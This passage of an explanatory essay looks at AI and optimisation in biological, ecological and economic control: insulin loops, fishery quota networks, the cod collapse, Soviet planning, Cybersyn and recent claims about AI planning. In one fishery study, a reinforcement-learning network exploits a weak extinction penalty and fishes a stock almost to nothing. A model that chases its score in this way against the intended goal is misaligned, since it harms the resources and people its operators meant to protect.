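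Doctors have already tried adaptive therapy without AI. Ma and colleagues cite a 2017 trial in which doctors treated 11 men with prostate cancer, pausing and restarting the drug at two thresholds. The trial is better evidence than any simulation that the approach is workable, though 11 men are too few to settle how well it works. *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* (Rabiei, Rempala and colleagues, 2026) lists a mismatch between the model and the patient among the main risks of letting AI choose treatments.

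### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a biological control loop already in routine use. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it themselves. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. The program is usually a conventional controller with a model of how insulin acts, and it does not need a neural network.

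Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested one such system on 168 people. Among the 112 who used it, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per 100 millilitres rose from 61% to 71%. The other 56 had a sensor and a pump but no automatic control, and their share stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

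The system works because its task is narrow. It measures one quantity and adjusts it mainly through one control, whose direction of effect is well known. It also takes new readings throughout the day, so it can correct a poor estimate of how strongly a particular person responds. The virtual cells that got the direction of a drug's effect right but its size badly wrong would be much less of a problem in a feedback loop like this, provided the early doses were small.

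Even so, the loop has to cope with delay. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, and a controller that ignored this would keep adding insulin for the same high reading, as the late planner did with its queue. Insulin controllers therefore track the doses that have not finished acting. They also have to dose cautiously, because most pumps cannot raise glucose if the program gives too much insulin. Many users still have to enter their meals, since food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it.

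### Designing one part

AI has progressed faster at designing the parts of living things than at controlling how living things behave. Researchers already use it to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell.

A low success rate can be good enough for this job, because a laboratory can test many designs and discard the failures. If each design had an independent one-in-ten chance of binding, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 88% of the time. But a doctor can't give one patient 20 treatments at once and keep whichever works, and a failed treatment may leave the patient in a worse state for the next one.

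To work as a medicine, a protein that binds its target must also reach the right tissue without causing harm elsewhere, and blocking the target must change the course of the disease. Wang and colleagues note that more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, often because acting on the chosen target doesn't alter the disease in enough patients.

Doctors first injected insulin into a patient in 1922, but American regulators did not approve a pump that both raised and lowered the dose automatically until 2016. For most of that time, the main obstacle was the lack of a way to measure glucose continuously.

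## Fisheries and ecosystems

A fishery manager may get only one survey a year, while an insulin controller gets a new glucose reading every few minutes. The manager has to use that survey of fish that can't be observed directly to set a quota, the amount people are allowed to catch. The stock (the population of fish in that area) can collapse if the quota is too high, and people lose food and income if it is too low. Surveys can be very inaccurate, and the effects of a bad quota may take years to show.

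### Two rules for setting the catch

A stock usually grows fastest at a medium size, because a small one has few fish to breed and a large one runs short of food. In the standard logistic model, S tonnes of fish left in the water after one season grow by

rS(1 − S/K)

before the next, where r is the maximum growth rate and K is the largest stock the area can support. With r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year when fishers leave 500 tonnes behind. They can then catch 100 tonnes out of 600 every year.

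Under a constant escapement rule, fishers catch all of the stock above a set level, here 500 tonnes, and nothing when the stock is below it. Under a fixed-fraction rule, they catch the same share of the stock every year, here one sixth. Both rules give a catch of 100 tonnes a year when conditions are steady. The table shows what happens after a disease cuts the stock to 420 tonnes.

| Year | Constant escapement: stock | Catch | Fixed fraction: stock | Catch |
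|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 0 | 420 | 70 |
| 2 | 517 | 17 | 441 | 74 |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 460 | 77 |
| 4 | 600 | 100 | 478 | 80 |
| 5 | 600 | 100 | 494 | 82 |

Constant escapement restores the stock in two years and gives a larger catch in the long run than taking a fixed fraction, but its total catch only overtakes the fixed fraction's in year 12. It is also more sensitive to survey errors. If the stock is 600 tonnes and a survey puts it at 720, constant escapement allows a catch of 220 tonnes and leaves 380, while the fixed fraction allows 120 and leaves 480.

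Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues note in *Pretty Darn Good Control* (2023) that most American fisheries harvest a roughly fixed fraction of the stock, with a safety margin. Except for salmon, constant escapement is less common because it requires closing the fishery whenever the stock falls below a set level.

### Teaching a network to set quotas

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) began with a simulated one-species fishery for which constant escapement was already known to be the best policy. A neural network set each year's quota from the size of the stock, without access to the growth equation. Over 100 runs, its total catch was indistinguishable from the optimum. It left slightly too many fish in the water, especially when the stock was very large, which had rarely happened in training.

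They also compared the network's quotas with real catches of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell steeply. The network would have set lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can tell from these records whether the hake would have recovered. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (2023) describes evaluating untried policies as a key challenge for environmental uses of reinforcement learning. Constant escapement would also close a sufficiently depleted fishery, so the hake comparison gives little reason to prefer a neural network.

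A second experiment had no known best answer. An ecosystem faced slowly worsening conditions that could tip it into a poor state, and reversing the change would take much more effort than preventing it. The baseline strategy offset each year's damage exactly, which left the ecosystem so near the tipping point that random variation eventually pushed it over in most runs. The network spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem further from that point. Its average yearly score was lower than the baseline's at first but higher after about 200 steps. In 3 of 100 runs, the ecosystem still degraded so far that the network stopped intervening.

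Montealegre-Mora and colleagues then compared a neural network with the two standard rules on simulated fisheries that were harder to manage. They tuned the rules' settings by trying many values in the same simulators.

| Simulated ecosystem | Result |
|---|---|
| One species, with a constant number of predators | The network rediscovers constant escapement, and the fixed fraction does considerably worse |
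| Two competing species and their predator, with fishing for one competitor | All three methods do about equally well |
| The same three species, with fishing for both competitors | The network does best and constant escapement worst |
| As above, while one competitor's growth rate halves over 100 years | The order is the same |

Runs that ended early usually did so because the predator had nearly died out. The standard rules ignored the predator, whereas the network cut back fishing when predators became scarce, which left them more to eat. The fixed-fraction rule could also avoid most crashes, but only at a rate so low that it gave up a considerable part of the catch.

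The network's policy resembled constant escapement, except that the stock level at which fishing stopped depended on the other species. A manager could write such a rule without a neural network. The researchers did not test one, so we can't tell how much of the network's advantage came from its flexibility and how much from having data on the predator.

The objective was the total catch over 200 years. If any species fell below a threshold in year t, the run ended with a penalty of 100/t. The penalty fell from 10 in year 10 to 0.5 in year 200, so the objective did little to protect species late in a run. In the one-species fishery, the network fished hard even when the stock was almost gone. The researchers suspect that this behavior persisted from early training, when extinction was often imminent and catching the last fish raised the score.

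### Fish of different ages

Real surveys are noisy, and a stock of many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) included both problems in a model of walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in Alberta. The model had 20 age classes, and about one year in 40 produced 10 to 30 times the typical number of young fish. Survey readings had a typical error of 10%.

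The table gives average scores over 500 runs of 1,000 years each, and scores are comparable only within a column. The precautionary rule, which the Canadian government recommends, bans fishing when the stock is below a set level. Above that level, the fraction of the stock that may be caught rises linearly with stock size up to a ceiling. The trophy objective counts only fish more than ten years old.

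| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, standard settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network that sees stock weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network that sees stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, a rule with three well-chosen settings did as well as a neural network with thousands of them. For a steady catch, catching a fixed fraction of the fish was nearly as good as anything else. A network had a large advantage, about 30%, only for the trophy objective. That network left each huge generation alone until the fish were old enough to count toward the objective, then caught most of them in a short burst. An ecologist had shown in 1969 that such bursts can be the best policy when fishers cannot avoid catching fish of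 every age.

The trophy results also show that an optimiser can miss a better policy. The fixed fraction scored higher than the optimised precautionary rule and the network with one measurement, although either of these could have reproduced it almost exactly.

### An exact answer or a realistic model

*Pretty Darn Good Control* compares exact solutions to simplified models with approximate solutions to more realistic ones. In these experiments, the more realistic models gave better results when people caught several interacting species or valued fish of a particular age. Otherwise, a simple rule usually did nearly as well as the best method.

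But, as in the bacteria study, the researchers tested each network in the simulator it had trained in, an advantage it would not have in a real fishery. Modeling a real fishery requires estimating parameters from data, and more realistic models have more parameters. The logistic model has two, the three-species model has 13, and some fishery models have more than 100. Thirty years of annual surveys provide only 30 readings per species. The simple rules also had an advantage, since the researchers tuned them in the complex simulator instead of deriving them from a one-species model.

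The 2023 study varied its parameters at random, by typical amounts of up to 20%, and the network still outperformed the constant escapement rule. However, the researchers retrained the network and retuned the rule for every new set of values. They therefore showed that the result did not depend on one lucky choice of parameters, but they did not show that a policy would work if its model were wrong. They also assumed perfect surveys and perfect compliance with the quotas.

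*MOOR*, by Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, came closer to testing how a policy performs when its model is wrong. Their program estimated a model from 50 years of simulated catches and fishing effort, then used it to compute a policy, which was tested in the true simulator. In the worst of three cases, three of the four estimates were about 10% off, but the policy scored only about 3% less than one based on the true model. This was still a mild test, because the catch records had no noise and the program was given the correct form of the equations.

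The errors in that case had a revealing pattern. In the model, the catch is

C = qeB,

where e is the fishing effort, B is the stock, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The program estimated B about 10% too high and q about 10% too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the predicted catches still matched the records. Catch records can therefore look right while the estimate of the stock is wrong.

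Work on real fisheries also suggests that extra flexibility needs good information. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (Collie, Bell and colleagues, 2026) finds that a rule that changes with a stock's productivity does better than a fixed rule when managers can measure a change and respond quickly, but worse when the signal is weak or the assessment comes late.

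### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod off Labrador and Newfoundland once supported the largest cod fishery in the world (Myers and Cadigan, 1994, *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*). U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, written before the stock collapsed, gives estimates of about 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s and 500,000 in the mid-1970s, after heavy fishing by foreign fleets. Canada extended its fishing limits in 1977 and sharply reduced fishing, and the stock recovered to about 1.2 million tonnes by 1984. The estimate for 1989 was about 800,000, but U.S. GLOBEC expected further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes a year. Instead the stock collapsed, and Canada banned fishing for it in July 1992.

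Government scientists had estimated the stock from research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, found that catch rates rose almost in proportion to the stock from 1978 to 1984. But from 1988 to 1990 catch rates rose while the stock fell, either because trawlers had become more efficient or because the remaining cod had gathered in a small area. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* supports the second explanation. Until 1992, about 1.5% of tows passed through very dense patches and brought up more than 500 kg each. After that, there were no such tows. In the equation above, q rose as B fell, so the catch for a given effort did not reveal the decline.

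The surveys also misled the scientists. An unusually high reading in the 1986 survey inflated the next year's estimate of the stock. Later surveys showed large numbers of young cod born in 1986 and 1987, but most of these fish had disappeared from the surveys by age five or six.

Researchers disagree about which error mattered most. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that reliance on catch rates was a prime cause of the overfishing. Murphy and Shelton, who worked for the fisheries department, replied that the 1986 survey distorted estimates in the mid-1980s far more than catch rates did. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, accepted that catch rates had inflated some estimates but found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size contributed significantly to the collapse.

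The catch figures were also unreliable. Hutchings and Ferguson, in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, suggest that unreported inshore catches may have tripled between the early 1980s and the end of the decade. Some scientists blamed natural causes for the collapse, but Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no sign that too few young fish had been joining six Canadian cod stocks. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20% in the number of young fish.

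### Would a better optimiser have saved the cod?

An AI planner would probably not have done better with the same estimates. Suppose that in the earlier example every survey shows twice the true stock. A manager who tries to take one sixth of the fish then takes a third. The remaining fish would have to increase by 50% to replace the catch, but they can increase by at most 40%, so the stock shrinks towards zero. Constant escapement is even worse, because with 600 tonnes in the water and a survey reading of 1,200, it allows a catch of 700, which is more than the entire stock. A neural network trained to follow either rule would make the same mistake.

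Machine learning might not have corrected the estimates either. A program trained on data from 1978 to 1984 would have learned that catch rates were a good guide to the stock, but soon after that period they no longer were.

A planner that accounted for the uncertainty might have done better. It could have given the survey less weight after its results jumped in 1986 while catch rates barely changed. It could also have considered the whole range of plausible stock sizes and avoided quotas that would be disastrous if the stock were at the low end. Caution makes sense even when the uncertainty is about the size of the stock rather than the effect of a quota, because catching too little for a year does much less harm than a collapse.

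But cautious quotas put people out of work, and someone has to be willing to impose them. By 1989, scientists had lowered their estimate of the stock, and fishing at the official target rate would have yielded about 125,000 tonnes. That year's quota, meant to keep the stock from shrinking further, was 235,000 tonnes. An AI adviser that recommended the lower figure could have been overruled too.

Canada reopened the fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 a year later, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW. Many groups welcomed the increase, but Rebecca Schijns, a fisheries scientist at the campaign group Oceana Canada, called it a political choice that put a weak stock at risk again.

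## Planning by computation in the Soviet Union and Chile

A planner for a whole economy has to compare unlike things, such as a tonne of steel and an hour of a welder's time, because using more of one can save some of the other. Firms in a market economy use prices to compare them. From 1920 onwards, economists argued about whether a government that abolished most markets could find a substitute for prices. This became known as the socialist calculation debate.

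### Mises on the price of a machine

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, machine and mine but lets people trade consumer goods. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the state can see how they value each. But nobody trades the machines, because the state owns them all, so they have no prices. Without those prices, planners cannot add up the costs of different ways of making something. Mises concluded that planners could not find the cheapest way to meet people's needs, even if they knew exactly what those needs were.

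His main example was a proposed railway. The line would save some coal and labour every year, but building it would use up iron, machines and other labour. Unless planners can express all of these in one unit, they cannot tell whether the line would save more than building it would use up.

Mises used an example to show why hours of labour, the obvious candidate for that unit, fail. One product takes 8 hours of work and two units of a raw material, while another takes 9 hours and one unit. If each unit of material takes an hour to extract, both products take 10 hours of labour in total. But the first uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce.

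Mises also considered letting state firms charge one another, but thought real prices could form only if each firm owned what it sold. He conceded that an unchanging economy could do without price calculations by repeating what the market had done before.

### Lange's board and Hayek's objection

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that prices could guide production even if they did not come from trades between owners. In his scheme, as described in *Capitalism as socialism*, people would freely choose their jobs and what to buy, so labour and consumer goods would have real markets. A central board would set the prices of everything else. Managers would have to treat these prices as fixed, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would raise the price of anything in shortage and lower it for anything in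 surplus. Lange concluded that this trial and error would lead to prices at which supply matched demand, as in a competitive market.

This is feedback control, and it can fail in the same way as the earlier queue controller. Suppose a price causes a shortage of 5 tonnes for each rouble it is too low. A board that adds 0.1 roubles for every tonne of shortage removes half the error at each step, so K is 0.5. If it adds 0.5 roubles per tonne, K is 2.5 and the price swings further from its target each time. Lange later acknowledged that he had simply assumed the process would settle down, though he pointed out that real markets also have delays and business cycles.

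The economist Friedrich Hayek questioned whether managers would follow the rules. The board could not check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method without working out what the alternatives would have cost, and the manager might have reasons to mislead it.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued more generally that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. These facts are scattered among millions of people and change daily. Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey them to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. He concluded that decisions must be left to people on the spot, who then need some way to learn what is happening elsewhere.

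Prices give them that information in compact form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users around the world use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. Hayek thought that markets do this imperfectly, but that people still "move in the right direction" without anyone giving an order.

Hayek's 1945 argument doesn't depend on tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but cannot put into words, though later writers often put more weight on it. A shipper can easily describe a half-empty steamer, but the ship may leave before a ministry has collected such reports from everyone.

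In 1967 Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations for the right prices in less than a second, which made the market look like a calculating device from an earlier age. He admitted that some problems might be too big for any computer. But a faster computer does not answer Hayek, whose objection was that nobody could assemble the numbers that go into the equations. (Whether modern AI could assemble them is a newer dispute.)

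### How much steel does it take to make steel?

Meanwhile, mathematicians and economists were working out the calculations a planner would need. The simplest is how much of each good to produce so that enough is left for consumers after industry has used what it needs. Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born American economist, won a Nobel prize for the standard method, input-output analysis, which he describes in *Structure of the World Economy* (Leontief, 1973).

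Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Producing one unit of coal uses up 0.2 units of coal and 0.1 units of steel. Producing one unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of coal and 0.4 units of steel. Consumers want 100 units of coal and 50 of steel. If x₁ is the total output of coal and x₂ is the total output of steel, then

x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 100,

x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 50.

For any number of goods, economists write this as x = Ax + d. Here x lists the outputs and d lists the final demands. A is a table of input requirements, with one row for each good used up, so its rows here are (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.4). The solution is

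x = (I − A)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example,

x₁ = (0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 50)/0.45 = 166.7,

x₂ = (0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 50)/0.45 = 111.1.

Steel output has to be more than twice what consumers want. A planner can also work out the answer in rounds, first counting the inputs needed for final demand, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

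| Rounds of inputs counted | Coal | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 135.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 151.0 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 158.9 | 103.3 |
| All | 166.7 | 111.1 |

A computer can do the arithmetic easily. According to Leontief, the hardest step is finding the hundreds or thousands of numbers in A. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) points out that the basic model also leaves out time, so it treats the steel needed to make coal as available at the same moment as the coal. And because the model has only one recipe for each good, it cannot be used to choose between recipes, which was the question Mises had asked about the railway.

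### Kantorovich's multipliers

In 1937 engineers from a plywood trust asked the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines so as to produce as much as possible in fixed proportions. To choose among the possible allocations, he developed a method that is now part of linear programming. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums.

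*L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner, 1990) illustrates it with two machines and two types of wood. The table shows how much of each type each machine can peel if it spends all its time on that type.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10 | 10 |
| Machine B | 20 | 40 |

The factory needs equal amounts of both types. If each machine peeled equal amounts of both, the total would be 18.3 units of each. Each unit of type 1 peeled on machine A means one less unit of type 2, whereas on machine B it means two less. The best plan therefore keeps A on type 1 full-time and splits B's time evenly between the two types, for a total of 20 units of each.

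Kantorovich found such plans by giving each product a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, and adjusting the numbers until the plan worked. Suppose he starts with 5 for type 1 and 3 for type 2. Machine A then produces the most value by peeling type 1, and B by peeling type 2, which gives 10 units of type 1 and 40 of type 2. This is too little of type 1, so he raises its multiplier to 6. Now B produces 120 units of value whichever type it peels, so it can switch between them to produce the right mix. Lange's board would adjust its prices in much the same way, but Kantorovich could make the adjustments on paper before production began.

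The multipliers therefore behave like prices. Type 1 is worth twice as much as type 2, and at those values neither machine's operator could produce more value by departing from the plan. If both types had the same price, the plan would fail because machine B would peel only type 2, leaving the factory with at most 10 units of type 1. Even at the right prices, machine B produces the same value whichever type it peels, so somebody still has to tell its operator how to divide the time.

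The calculation also gives a value for machine time. With 10% more time on B, the factory could make 1.33 more units of each type, compared with 0.67 more for the same increase on A. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics with Kantorovich, called such values shadow prices. An optimal plan has one for each resource and product. In later problems, Kantorovich found values that acted as an interest rate and as rents for land, water and forests, which Soviet planners had treated as free.

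In principle, this method answers Mises, because it values capital goods that nobody has traded. It does not refute Hayek, who agreed that even a single mind with all the facts would need such values, because it leaves open how planners would get those facts. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains that planners must decide how much each product is worth relative to the others, or fix the proportions they want. They also need accurate data on every resource and on what every factory can do. In 1983 the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products and nearly 50,000 industrial establishments. Shalizi adds that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners.

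### What Soviet planners actually did

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, never ran the economy by these methods. It used material balances, tables listing where the supply of each important good would come from and who would receive it. In the later Soviet decades, Gosplan drew up balances for about 2,000 groups of products, while other agencies handled thousands more. Planners did much of this work by hand, as *Optimizing things in the USSR* recounts, and each correction upset other balances. For example, making more steel required more coal, which took more steel to produce.

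In the coal and steel table, stopping after one round of corrections leaves steel output more than a quarter too low. When time ran out, planners often cut deliveries to low-priority users, especially makers of consumer goods, or told factories to manage with less. This allowed the state to concentrate on heavy industry and weapons. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly and outproduced Germany in tanks, but the state's seizure of farms and grain in the early 1930s helped cause a famine that killed millions. The system was much worse at producing the right range of goods for ordinary people.

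It also gave managers strong reasons to hide what they knew. Bonuses depended on meeting the target, and planners usually set next year's target a little above this year's output. Suppose a factory with a target of 100 could make 120. Doing so might raise its next target to 120 or more, leaving no margin for a late delivery. A sensible manager would produce about 102 and argue that even this had been difficult.

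Managers exaggerated their needs for the same reason. Suppose that, in the coal and steel example, the steelworks claimed to need 0.45 units of steel for each unit produced instead of 0.4. The planners would raise the steel target from 111.1 to 122.0, and the works could meet it with 6.1 units left over to hoard or trade. Planners knew about this and routinely cut requests. But if they cut every request by 10%, a steelworks that reported its true need would receive only 0.36 units for each unit it had to produce and would miss its target, so the cuts encouraged more exaggeration.

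Some results were extreme examples of Goodhart's law. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state within a year. Farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding animals, while officials took livestock from households and bought meat in other regions. Officials then reported meeting the target of 150,000 tonnes. The next year, with its herds depleted, the region delivered only about 30,000 tonnes. Larionov died that autumn, apparently by suicide. In Uzbekistan, officials reported cotton that nobody had grown, and investigators in the 1980s found false reports totalling millions of tonnes over several years.

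A measure could also reward waste directly. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote a fiercely anti-socialist foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises, describes how planners set firms' profits as a percentage of their costs, so firms that spent more were allowed more profit. Maltsev overstates the effect of this rule when he blames it for ruining whole economies, but it clearly gave firms a reason to raise their costs.

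Making one factory more efficient could cause trouble elsewhere in the economy. Gardner retells a story from the émigré economist Aron Katsenelinboigen about a Leningrad railway-carriage factory that halved its scrap by using Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal. Local steel plants had relied on that scrap, so party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer a charge of sabotaging the economy. The military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

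Kantorovich wrote to Gosplan proposing to reform the prices used in planning, and Gosplan replied that this was unnecessary. In 1943 he gave up economics because it had become dangerous. His main book on the subject, largely complete by then, was not published until 1959. *Programming the USSR*, a study based on archives and interviews, describes how Soviet mathematicians gained influence over economics after Stalin's death. But most practical uses of Kantorovich's methods were in transport and similar problems.

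Nobody knows how the Soviet economy would have performed under an optimal plan, but Kantorovich thought the obstacles went beyond mathematics. *Mathematics in Economics* (Kantorovich, 1975) reports that much of the data needed was inaccurate or had never existed, and that planning for the whole nation still had no generally accepted form. Authorities judged managers by actual prices, not by the model's valuations. Kantorovich said success also depended on giving people a personal interest in supplying correct and complete information, which was "not an easy job either".

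### Glushkov's network

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, thought a computer network could replace most of the paperwork. In 1962 he proposed using existing telephone lines to link a central computer in Moscow to as many as 200 computing centres in large cities, and to link those centres to up to 20,000 sites such as factories. Data would enter the network where people produced it, and authorised users anywhere could consult it and use it for planning. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to drop the idea because it was too controversial. The project later became known as OGAS, from the Russian initials for a national automated system.

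The Soviet plan for a national computer network never received full approval. The Central Statistical Administration already collected the country's economic data and did not want to lose control of it. In October 1970 the Politburo, the party's top committee, considered a version of the plan, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued against it. The leaders approved a reduced programme in which ministries and factories built their own computer systems. Many of these systems were incompatible, and they did not form a national network.

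The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames the project's failure mainly on rivalry between institutions, each protecting its own authority. Cost was another obstacle. Glushkov expected the project to take 15 years and cost 20 billion roubles. Some economists also thought giving firms more independence would help more than giving planners better computers.

If OGAS had been built, it might have exposed some false reports, for example by comparing the steel one factory said it had shipped with what another said it had received. But this check would have failed if both managers benefited from the same lie. The network also would not have changed the bonuses that encouraged lying.

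### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile tried a smaller system under very different conditions. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, nationalised many firms, and the state soon had more of them than it knew how to manage. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Their project, Cybersyn, had four parts:

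- a telex network that linked firms to the capital, Santiago;
- software called Cyberstride, which looked for unusual changes in daily figures on production;
- a simulator of the Chilean economy;
- an operations room where officials could view the results from seven swivel chairs.

The telex network was the most complete part of Cybersyn. Firms sent in data on matters such as output, raw materials and absent workers, and a mainframe computer compared the data with expected values. Beer wanted warnings of a problem to go first to the plant's managers, and to higher officials only if the managers failed to fix it within a set time. This is closer to Hayek's idea of leaving decisions to the person on the spot than to central planning. Cybersyn did not calculate what each firm should produce or who should receive it.

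The rest of the system was less advanced. The simulator remained experimental, and the operations room was a prototype with hand-drawn graphs. According to the historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined some part of the system by May 1973.

Medina also tells of a cement factory whose manager noticed that coal was running short and went to the mine to sort it out. Cybersyn's warning about the shortage arrived several days later, too late to be useful because it was based on old measurements.

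Project Cybersyn's best-known use came in October 1972, when truck owners, joined by many shopkeepers and professionals, went on strike against the Chilean government. Trucks carried much of the country's food and fuel, so the strike threatened to bring Chile to a halt. Officials set up a command centre and used the telex network to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were available. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. People read the messages and decided what to do, so the emergency tested the telex machines and the organisation around them much more than the software.

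Nobody can say how the strike would have gone without Cybersyn. Officials at the time found the network valuable, and admirers credit it with helping the government survive, often repeating that it enabled about 200 loyal trucks to do the work of tens of thousands. But the government also used emergency powers and requisitioned vehicles, while workers and volunteers kept factories open and distributed food. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military commanders into the cabinet.

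Samothrakis calls Cybersyn the closest that any largely automated planning system has come to operating. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* links it to Lange's hope that computers would answer Mises and Hayek. Both descriptions make it sound more like an economic planner than it was. Cybersyn did not set prices, print money or control private firms, and it could not end the political conflict or American pressure on the economy. This weakens any criticism of it based on the scarcity of goods or on inflation, which had reached several hundred per cent a year by 1973. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and abandoned the project, which had been under way for less than two years.

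## Does AI overturn the case against central planning?

In August 2026, Martin Sandbu, an economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, revived Lange's idea that a computer could do the market's job. He argued that AI might make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time. In the article's opening, reprinted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he says this could happen even if AI fulfils only part of its promise. His main reason is that AI could go beyond prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost", a line the economist Craig Pirrong quotes in a scathing reply, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. A planner with such predictions would have the figures that Hayek thought nobody could assemble.

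The same month, *The Economist* reported that some Chinese economists see AI as a cure for the failures of Soviet planning. According to Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде*, neural networks would track purchases and stock levels in real time and decide what to produce. As an example of the Soviet failures, Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм* cites the tinned seaweed that piled up in shops in the 1980s after planners ordered far more than people wanted. P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process* records that Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, had already predicted that data would make the planned economy bigger.

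Chinese economists do not all agree. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou (2025) argues that AI improves planning inside firms and governments, but that such planning works best within a competitive market. According to *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics* (Varoufakis, 2026), some Chinese Marxists think open-source AI and industrial robots could keep China's wealth in manufacturing and out of property speculation, which would not require a central plan.

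Critics of AI planning make four main objections, and AI has weakened some of them much more than others.

### Can a computer solve the equations?

Valentin Boboc of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, replied to Sandbu that without money, people would have to compare goods in pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n goods, which is 45 for 10 goods and about 500 billion for a million. Boboc also cites the economist Lucas Engelhardt, who estimated that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people means solving 480 trillion equations. This would take the leading supercomputers about 10.5 billion billion years.

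Both numbers depend on how the planner sets up the problem. With a common unit of account, the planner needs only a million prices for a million goods, instead of 500 billion exchange rates. Engelhardt gets 480 trillion by having the planner choose an amount of every good for every person. If the planner paid people wages and let them shop, as even Mises allowed, it would need to choose only 80,000 totals, one for each good.

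The time also depends on which unknowns appear in each equation. If every equation could involve every unknown, the standard method would take about (2/3)N³ operations for N equations. For 480 trillion equations, that is about 7 × 10⁴³ operations. A machine doing 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 12 quintillion years, which is close to Engelhardt's figure. But most products use only a small share of all possible inputs. A bakery, for example, needs flour and electricity but no ship propellers. Most entries in a table of input requirements are therefore zero, and a computer can skip them.

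Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, the best-known advocates of computerised planning, rely on this kind of calculation. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) describes their proposal as planning in physical units by repeatedly balancing inputs and outputs. In the earlier coal and steel example, each round halved the remaining shortfall, so 20 rounds would reduce it to about a millionth of its original size. If the Soviet Union's 12 million products each needed 100 direct inputs and the shortfall shrank at the same rate, those 20 rounds would take 24 billion multiplications, which a good desktop computer could finish in minutes.

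Fernández Salguero ran 90 rounds for 2,600 sectors in 0.008 seconds, but the test economy was unrealistically simple because the average sector used the products of only 1.3 others.

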